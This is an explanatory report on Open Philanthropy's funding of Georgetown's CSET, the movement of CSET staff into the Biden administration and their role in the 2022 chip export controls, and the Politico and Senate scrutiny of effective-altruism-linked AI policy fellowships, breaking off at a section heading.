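# Open Philanthropy's Funding of Georgetown's CSET and the Debate over Effective Altruism in Washington

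## The grants that created CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect national and international security, and it writes mainly for US policymakers. CSET opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, whose later grants brought the total to more than $100 million. Several CSET staff have since held senior posts in the White House. Critics say this gives the effective altruism movement a way to shape US AI policy. CSET replies that it alone decides what it studies and recommends.

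Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it has directed more than $4 billion to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself, among other areas. Open Philanthropy therefore funds both the movement and causes it favours, which helps explain why critics treat its grants as the movement's money. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving,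 saying that it wanted to help more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz find places to give (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The CSET grants described here were all made before the change.

### Four grants and several totals

Open Philanthropy made four known grants to CSET, all through Georgetown University. It explained the first at length in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and the later ones in a few lines each. Two were for general support, which funds an organisation's work as a whole rather than a named project. The smallest paid for a study of dual-use research in the biosciences, which is research that could serve harmful as well as beneficial ends.

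| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | None stated | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| August 2021 or soon after | $3,330,000 | Three years | Study of the extent and risks of dual-use bioscience research |
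| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

About 97% of this money came from the foundation's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The remaining $3.33 million came from its work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to Open Philanthropy's description of the bioscience project.

Press accounts give at least four figures for the funding, all of which can be reconciled with the table. The $55 million figure is the founding grant alone. In 2021, CSET announced that its main funder had increased its grant by $42 million; the last two grants in the table total $42.25 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021. That is the sum of $55 million and $42 million, so the newspaper seems to have left out the $8 million grant of January 2021. "More than $100 million" is CSET's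 own description of its total funds from 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy's grants alone exceed $100 million, but only if the $8 million is included.

The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported at the time that the 2021 money would sustain CSET through 2025. Neither the foundation nor CSET appears to have announced a further grant. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the foundation changed how it publishes its grants when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Each of its funds now has its own set of featured grants in place of one central database, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

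CSET's donor lists are somewhat useful, but they look cumulative, so a donor's place at the top is not evidence of new money. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more, in both CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the standing list in CSET's *Funding Policy*. Neither list states a period. Both place the Hewlett Foundation in the band that starts at $1 million, although Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of only $275,000 to CSET in October 2024. The band makes sense if CSET was also counting older gifts, such as the $2 million that the Hewlett Foundation awarded in November 2019.

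CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more informative because it lists only the donors who gave in 2025. The largest were Craig Falls and Google.org, at $1 million or more each. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is listed. The foundation probably made no new gift that year, though CSET may still have been spending earlier ones. If so, CSET had a lot of funding to replace. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. For the listed donors of 2025 to match that, Falls and Google.org would have had to give more than $10 million between them.

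### The case for the first grant

Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2019 grant is the best evidence of what it wanted from CSET. Because the explanation is public and CSET staff reviewed it before publication, it is a better guide to Open Philanthropy's declared aims than to its private ones.

Open Philanthropy expected progress in AI to be good for society on the whole, with some risk from accidents and deliberate misuse. It reasoned that if research kept moving quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent. Such action, whether funding or regulation, could greatly change the benefits and risks, but in ways that depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Given that uncertainty, it made more sense to fund people who would give good advice when the decisions arrived than to fund a particular policy, and Open Philanthropy presented the grant in those terms.

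The foundation also argued that national security officials, who would receive the advice, often focus too much on technological superiority and equate it with security. It took this claim from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig that Open Philanthropy had paid to publicise. A country that is ahead can still suffer accidents and what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any single part. His example is the First World War. For AI, the foundation had in mind arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early for fear of losing the means to attack at all. It thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse, and it wanted policymakers to take them seriously.

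The second claim, that Washington underrates AI accidents, matters for the later dispute because it is a substantive position, whereas almost anyone could share the general aim of good advice. Open Philanthropy said openly that it hoped officials would adopt this position.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was central to Open Philanthropy's case for funding it. He had led the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence community, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy held background conversations about him with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, and concluded that they respected him. It also believed that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. As evidence, it cited his years in global health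 and his role in founding New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on cultured meat. The interest it described is close to a definition of effective altruism, though the foundation did not use that term here.

The rest of the founding team looked more like a conventional national security shop. Of the seven colleagues whom the foundation named, four had held government posts:

- Dewey Murdick, director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.
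- William Hannas, lead analyst, had been the Central Intelligence Agency's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology.
- Michael Sulmeyer, senior fellow, had directed cyber policy plans and operations in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
- Jamie Baker, distinguished fellow, had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow, taught at Georgetown and wrote on cybersecurity and statecraft. Tessa Baker, director of operations, had consulted for government executives. Only Helen Toner, director of strategy and plans, had a direct tie to the funder, as a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. She became CSET's interim head in September 2025, when Murdick stepped down (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025), and is now executive director.

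Open Philanthropy repeated CSET's own goals in making its case for the grant. Two of them were typical of a think tank: assessing technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, and writing reports and briefings with practical policy options. Another was to prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community". People who now point to CSET alumni in government are describing a purpose that the funder stated openly, though it is fair to ask whether that purpose was proper.

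Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. It acknowledged that the grant was large compared with its other individual grants, and said this was partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

### The worry about regulation

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. It wrote that advanced AI was so poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that any new organisation would face unanticipated problems. It also feared that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful at that time, and that CSET might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to the link between AI and security. The foundation went ahead because it believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully.

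The funder's own account listed early regulation among the ways the grant could go wrong, which counts against the charge that the grant was meant to produce AI regulation. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, returned to the problem in 2020 in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He wrote that he did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by shifting development to states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, separate from doubt about whether it could be reached. Such uncertainty was often enough to keep the foundation from pursuing a goal. He listed the CSET grants under a different heading, better-informed training and advice for governments, especially on matters such as technology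 competition between great powers.

This only partly clears the foundation. A funder that thought regulation "premature" in 2019 might welcome it later, and Open Philanthropy did move in that direction. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by the foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, named California's SB 53, a law that places safety requirements on large AI developers, among the kinds of work they found valuable. They remained sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. A critic could also answer that regulation is the wrong test, because the 2019 grant was an open attempt to influence how officials think about AI, and such influence can lead to regulation without anyone having planned it. That is a reasonable point, but it is a weaker charge than saying the foundation intended to bring about regulation, and the published record supports only the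 weaker charge.

### Matheny's departure

Among its reservations, Open Philanthropy had written that Matheny's leadership contributed substantially to the case for the grant, and that if he left "we would need to reconsider our support". On 8 March 2021 CSET announced that he was joining the White House, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). FedScoop reported that Murdick took over as interim director. Five months later, Open Philanthropy made the grant of $38.92 million.

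The five-year founding grant had more than two years left, so Open Philanthropy could have waited to see how CSET fared under a new head. Instead it added about 70% of the original amount. Muehlhauser also investigated the new grant, so he almost certainly knew about the earlier condition. In its short public rationale, Open Philanthropy described the money as a supplement to its first grant and did not mention Matheny or the change of leadership.

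The simplest explanation is that the foundation did reconsider and was satisfied with what it found. Murdick had been on the founding team that it praised in 2019. By the time of the announcement, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, and a think tank of that size depends less on its founder than one that is still mostly a plan. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was "validation funding". He was speaking for the recipient, however, and the foundation did not publish its own assessment.

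A more suspicious reading is that the foundation had no reason to reconsider its support because Matheny's departure was a success: he left for the National Security Council, the sort of role for which CSET was supposed to prepare people. CSET itself treated such moves as an achievement, and mentioned former staff at the National Security Council in the same announcement as the new money. But nothing in the foundation's published reasons supports the further claim that it paid more because Matheny was now in the White House.

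Another possibility is that his departure made little difference. Open Philanthropy had already added $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still director, and talks about a larger sum may have begun before he left. The first explanation needs the fewest assumptions, and it is compatible with the foundation having been pleased about his new job. The sequence counts against the idea that the foundation's support depended on Matheny's leadership.

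## From CSET to the White House

Matheny was one of at least four people from CSET who joined the Biden administration in 2021. The others were Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, according to The Wire China (2025), a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about US limits on chip sales. The magazine links all four to those limits, so chip policy is a good way to examine what CSET's alumni did in government.

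### Four careers

Matheny joined the White House as a deputy assistant to the president, the National Security Council's (NSC's) coordinator for technology and national security, and a deputy director of the White House science office, FedScoop reported. He left in June 2022. In July he became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), prepared for a congressional hearing. Before CSET, he had run IARPA and served as an assistant director of national intelligence, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. That experience gave the White House good reason to want him whether or not CSET existed.

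At CSET, Chhabra, a former speechwriter, co-wrote reports on chips. He later held the same coordinator's title on Biden's NSC that Matheny had held in 2021. By September 2025 he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. He started in government as a director for technology and national security at the NSC, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates his later post, White House special adviser for AI, from June 2023 to January 2025. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman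 Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. His time at CSET probably mattered more than Matheny's did, because he came to the White House from academia and has never worked for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

Khan, who also wrote chip reports for CSET, helped design the Biden controls. Buchanan also credits Khan and Chhabra with work on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. The Wire China's list of CSET alumni seems to include a fifth official, Chris McGuire, but the same article says he had led research at the National Security Commission on AI.

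Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that one purpose of its grant was to prepare people for policy roles, so these moves were no surprise. Critics have objected more to the terms of the moves than to the moves themselves.

### How the government borrows staff

Buchanan entered the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other bodies for a limited time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explains the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

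An assignment begins with a written agreement between the agency and the lending organisation. The employee must consent and must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days. OPM does not have to approve the agreement.

The agency can then bring the person in by appointment or on detail. An appointee becomes a federal employee for the length of the assignment. Someone on detail remains an employee of the organization that lent them for most purposes and stays under its leave system. Either way, the agreement should guarantee that the person can return to their old job or a comparable one.

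The two organisations negotiate who pays. The law allows the agency to cover all, some or none of the cost, so an outside organisation can lend the government a worker for free. OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share.

The agreement must also cover supervision. Borrowed staff can lead projects and assign work, but they cannot give federal employees annual ratings, discipline them or reward them. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Either side can end it at any time, which gives the lending organization some leverage, at least in principle.

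The agreement must record the person's duties, the goals of the assignment, the division of costs and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply. Agencies must keep accurate records, but since 1997 they have not had to send the agreements to OPM. An outsider may have to request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Washington Examiner did.

Federal ethics law bars borrowed staff from taking part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. OPM's summary of that ban does not mention the organisation's donors, so someone on loan from a university could apparently obey the rule while working on a policy that affected the investments of the university's funder. This gap became a political issue because of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

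### Buchanan's assignment

While at the White House, Matheny used the IPA to hire Buchanan, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The newspaper did not report how long this arrangement lasted.

On those terms taxpayers paid for his work, and Georgetown only advanced the money. Another White House office offers a better example of donor-paid staff. The Washington Times (2022), summarising a Politico investigation, reported that the investment firm of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was covering the salaries of fellows who advised the president on science. The money went through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that could place the fellows under the same 1970 law. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of Buchanan's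 work before he entered government, which surely helped his reputation, but the reported records do not show it paying for his work afterwards.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had scrupulously obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. Nothing in the records contradicts his account.

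His reply, however, addresses who gave him orders, not how he got the job. CSET's founding director picked a colleague from CSET. Much hiring in Washington works this way, and Buchanan was well qualified, but the shared employer probably affected who took part in making the policy. It is harder to establish whether it also affected the policy itself.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chips included Nvidia's A100, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). Exporters would need a licence, and officials would deny applications by default. The government also applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, so that companies in other countries could not supply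 the chips instead.

Several of the officials involved had argued for similar measures in print. At CSET, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had co-written reports that urged the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Buchanan had also argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that competition in AI would depend more on computing power than on data. The National Security Commission on AI also recommended export controls in 2021. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question. They were not fully independent of each other, because Matheny belonged to both.

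The Wire China reports that the group had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, the group turned its ideas into a plan and extended it to AI chips. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

The evidence is strongest for Chhabra. Several former officials described him as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said Chhabra knew exactly what he was doing from his first day.

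Buchanan mainly contributed the argument that computing power was the thing to control. The Examiner notes that the news site Semafor called him one of the policy's key architects as well. At CSIS, he said that he left chipmaking equipment, the other half of the policy, to other experts and could take no personal credit for bringing in the Netherlands and Japan.

Matheny's role is less clear. He led White House technology policy while the plan took shape, but he had left by the time it was published. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan listed the small group that pushed for the controls as Chhabra, Khan, McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. He mentioned Matheny only as the person who asked how many other such opportunities might exist.

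They did not get everything they wanted. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had always favoured the most aggressive version, but Biden asked for narrow, tailored controls. One tougher option was to use the foreign direct product rule to impose a near-total ban on chipmaking equipment, but the administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. Buchanan also recalled a colleague telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

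### The separate rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a much broader rule than the 2022 controls, though some accounts confuse the two. Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as an attempt to set global terms for the market in advanced chips. It required authorisation for exports and re-exports, with exceptions for friendly countries, and also covered the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), as Fortune (2025) reported. While the 2022 controls were aimed at China, the framework affected dozens of countries and created opposing alliances that crossed party lines, according to Semafor.

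Nvidia and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked the framework. In April 2025, Buchanan, by then out of government, was still defending limits on where the chips could go, Combs (2025) reported in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May.

That decision did not end the controls on China. The Examiner describes Buchanan's work on restricting chips to China and then says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which could leave readers thinking that his main achievement had been undone. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 did not call for removing the existing controls, but the administration weakened them in August by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China a less powerful chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the proceeds.

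### From a shared employer to a donor's influence

Open Philanthropy paid for CSET, CSET's researchers called for chip controls, several of them went into government, and the government imposed chip controls. These facts form the case for donor influence, but they would be much stronger evidence if the foundation had been known to want the controls or to have discussed them with the officials. The Wire China's long history of the policy does not mention Open Philanthropy, though that proves little by itself, since its reporters may not have asked.

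The content of the policy also fits this theory poorly. Open Philanthropy had wanted CSET to temper officials' attachment to technological superiority. Three weeks before the controls were issued, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. If the foundation was steering its former grantees, they promoted the outlook it had warned about. The foundation may have changed its mind or seen a safety benefit in keeping chips scarce, but a critic would need evidence for that.

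Some evidence suggests that the controls had a motive beyond the official one. The public justification stressed military uses such as nuclear weapons modelling. Chhabra told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the development of language models had also been a big focus in 2022, and that the military uses were the easiest for people to understand. Buchanan says the controls made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Both men, however, describe the aim as staying ahead of China, and neither presents the controls as a way to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI itself.

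Much of the policy might have happened without CSET, because security officials in both parties were already moving toward it. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019, extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to hold back its best chipmaking machines. Time describes Biden as intensifying a policy that began under Trump. Republicans in Congress welcomed the 2022 controls and asked for more. Fortune (2025) reported that early in 2025 Trump's new team took up some aims that Biden's more hawkish officials had failed to win agreement for inside his administration.

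This explains the limits on chipmaking equipment better than the limits on AI chips. Earlier measures mostly targeted particular companies. Cutting off a whole country from the best AI chips was new and surprised industry analysts. It also depended more than the other controls on a belief about computing power that few senior officials held in 2021. Buchanan recalls that they were occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine at the time. Without him and his colleagues, the United States would probably still have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking, but it might well have taken longer to restrict AI chips.

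A shortage of technical staff in government helps explain why such a small group could matter. OPM recommends the IPA for posts that are hard to fill, such as those in information technology. CSET had people who understood both chips and security policy, so an administration that wanted such people would naturally look there. Donor influence is also part of the explanation, because Open Philanthropy had paid to build up that supply of experts, and a funder that does so gains some influence over policy even if it never asks for anything.

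The foundation may also have chosen people who already held these views. The Examiner makes this point itself, but notes that such funding can still give wealthy donors' preferences more weight. Buchanan's career partly fits this explanation. He was writing about AI policy at Harvard by about 2016, well before CSET existed, but his conviction about computing power came between 2018 and 2020, overlapping with his time at CSET. He attributes it to technical results, especially a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve with more computing power, and to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 that year. By his account, then, the evidence that persuaded him came from AI companies. Dario Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic co-wrote the paper. That research is a better-documented outside influence on Buchanan's thinking than anything Open Philanthropy is known to have told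 him.

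## The Politico investigation and the political campaign that followed

Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy became a public controversy on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Most of the article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit separate from CSET. Horizon places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Senator Ted Cruz later used the article against the Biden administration.

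### Fellows, grants and company ties

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who came straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI. Other current and former fellows worked for congressional committees and for the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

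Bordelon established less about what the fellows did. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help draft legislation, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Senate offices have an obvious reason to play down the role of outside staff, but Bordelon did not identify any provision that a fellow had written or changed.

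He reported more about the RAND Corporation, which Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had led since 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Also in April, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Matheny also recommended licensing, before a House committee and in the Washington Post. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott's detailed plan was ready in April, so it probably predated the money, which gives Hiday's claim some support.

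The foundation also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

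Bordelon mentioned CSET in about eight sentences, several of which only listed it among other think tanks. He described its funding, reported that its experts had testified about existential risk from AI and that it hosted Horizon fellows, and quoted its assurance that it controls its own research. He did not report that Open Philanthropy had chosen a CSET research topic, or that anyone then at CSET was promoting licensing.

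CSET was a major grantee, though. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. If that total includes the AI programme's grants to CSET, about 30% of it went to CSET. Bordelon may have focused less on CSET because research reports are less striking than privately paid staff in Senate offices.

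Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both used to work at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. These ties are good evidence that the two organisations share a professional circle, but not evidence about how CSET chooses its research. The criticisms that Bordelon collected were mostly about Horizon and licensing.

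### Present harms and licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as biased systems, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He argued that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest.

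Hiday replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation also funded many people who did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Neither reply really answers Venkatasubramanian, who worried that Congress would legislate on only one of the two problems, even if analysts studied both. Whether he was right depends on how scarce congressional attention is, and Bordelon offers little evidence on that. He quoted Senator Mitt Romney, who said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fright about AI, but he gave no example of a bill on present harms that stalled as a result.

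Raji objected that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and other leaders. Levine argued the reverse, that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies that already had vast resources, while start-ups building less dangerous systems would avoid them.

Raji and Levine could both be right about different companies. A licence required only for the most powerful models would not affect a start-up that stays small, but it would hinder one trying to catch up with OpenAI. Raji's concern is about the second kind of company, which Levine's answer does not address. The leading companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, whereas Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". If the foundation's grantees were promoting licensing to benefit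 Anthropic, they were doing so even though one of the company's founders had publicly rejected it.

### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called that a conflict of interest.

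Levine rejected the idea that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND said the same of Matheny, who had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, in September 2023. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices.

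Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was harder to explain away, because it was an ordinary investment in a company that AI law would affect. He told Politico that he had invested to promote safety, and that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". In 2025 he transferred the stake to charity. The transfer addresses the suspicion that he was trying to enrich himself, but some conflict of interest may remain, because if the proceeds pay for more grants, the causes he supports still gain when Anthropic does well.

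Stretton overstates these facts by calling Open Philanthropy the AI industry, when it is a foundation with ties to two AI companies. His underlying rule does not depend on that claim, because a funder that wants particular laws has a policy interest whether or not it stands to make money. Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to take catastrophic risks seriously. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. That comparison helps Horizon only if the other funders have no policy interests of their own, since otherwise Stretton's rule would apply to them as well.

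### Disclosure and the 2022 document

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies. He called for full disclosure and asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

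Levine replied that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. He said that even then the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said that Horizon was now independent, but he did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the initial grant.

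Much of Bordelon's information came from public web pages. Horizon's site listed fellows' placements and mentioned the OpenAI background of the fellow in Blumenthal's office. That makes it hard to call the programme secret, though its funding was less transparent. The Washington Examiner later reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the initial grant. Horizon may have become independently managed, but it still relied heavily on the couple's money.

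Both organisations told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests" in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the passage about shared interests.

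The two statements can be reconciled, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and still think them unlikely. But an invitation like this influences who applies, which can have some of the effects of screening even if no one is rejected for their views. Later information about the fellows suggests that any such effect was limited. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

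The same article also discussed export controls, which were closer to CSET's work than licensing was. One Horizon fellow had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon said that host offices entirely determine what fellows do.

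### From one donor to "Big Tech"

Other outlets made stronger claims when they retold the story. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had quoted critics who thought the network was hidden, but he had not used the word "covertly" himself. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing", although two of the three senators working with Schumer on AI were Republicans.

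Congress turned first to RAND. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties objected to RAND's planned AI research partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They complained of a lack of transparency and said the agency had not announced a competitive process for its grants.

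Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a broader approach and wrote on 1 July 2024 to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given agencies more than 100 tasks on AI, but the White House had reported only 150 new hires for AI roles by April. Cruz suspected that the rest of the work had been done by staff borrowed under the 1970 law that Ben Buchanan had used to join the White House. In all four letters he cited Bordelon's article for the concern that outside fellows were shaping policy to suit their funders.

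Cruz's reasoning is clearest in his letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He gave as examples Eric Schmidt, for funding White House science staff, and Moskovitz, whom he called a leader of effective altruism. Citing a March 2024 New York Post article, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He concluded that, in effect, "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside and advancing an anti-competitive agenda.

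Neither example supports that conclusion. Both men made their fortunes in technology, but Cruz did not identify any company that was paying an official. He could have cited Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which Bordelon had reported, to argue for a link to a company, but he did not mention it. A footnote names two officials who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but having worked for a company is not the same as being on its payroll while in government. The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, makes the same unsupported claim.

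Neither the Commerce letter nor the press release names CSET. Cruz did not name Horizon in the body of the letter either, so a reader would learn only that a billionaire had "fellows" in the government.

Cruz's argument about records was stronger, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2022 that the government did not know how often agencies borrowed staff in this way, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*. Cruz asked the agencies for names, duties and copies of the agreements by 15 July. Commerce had not answered an earlier inquiry from committee staff, he wrote, and it is unclear whether any of the four agencies answered this one. In September 2024 he put a more precise question to Matheny, asking what part RAND had played in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's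 *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Matheny had told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed a key executive action expected the following week, the Examiner reported.

### Effective altruism as an enemy

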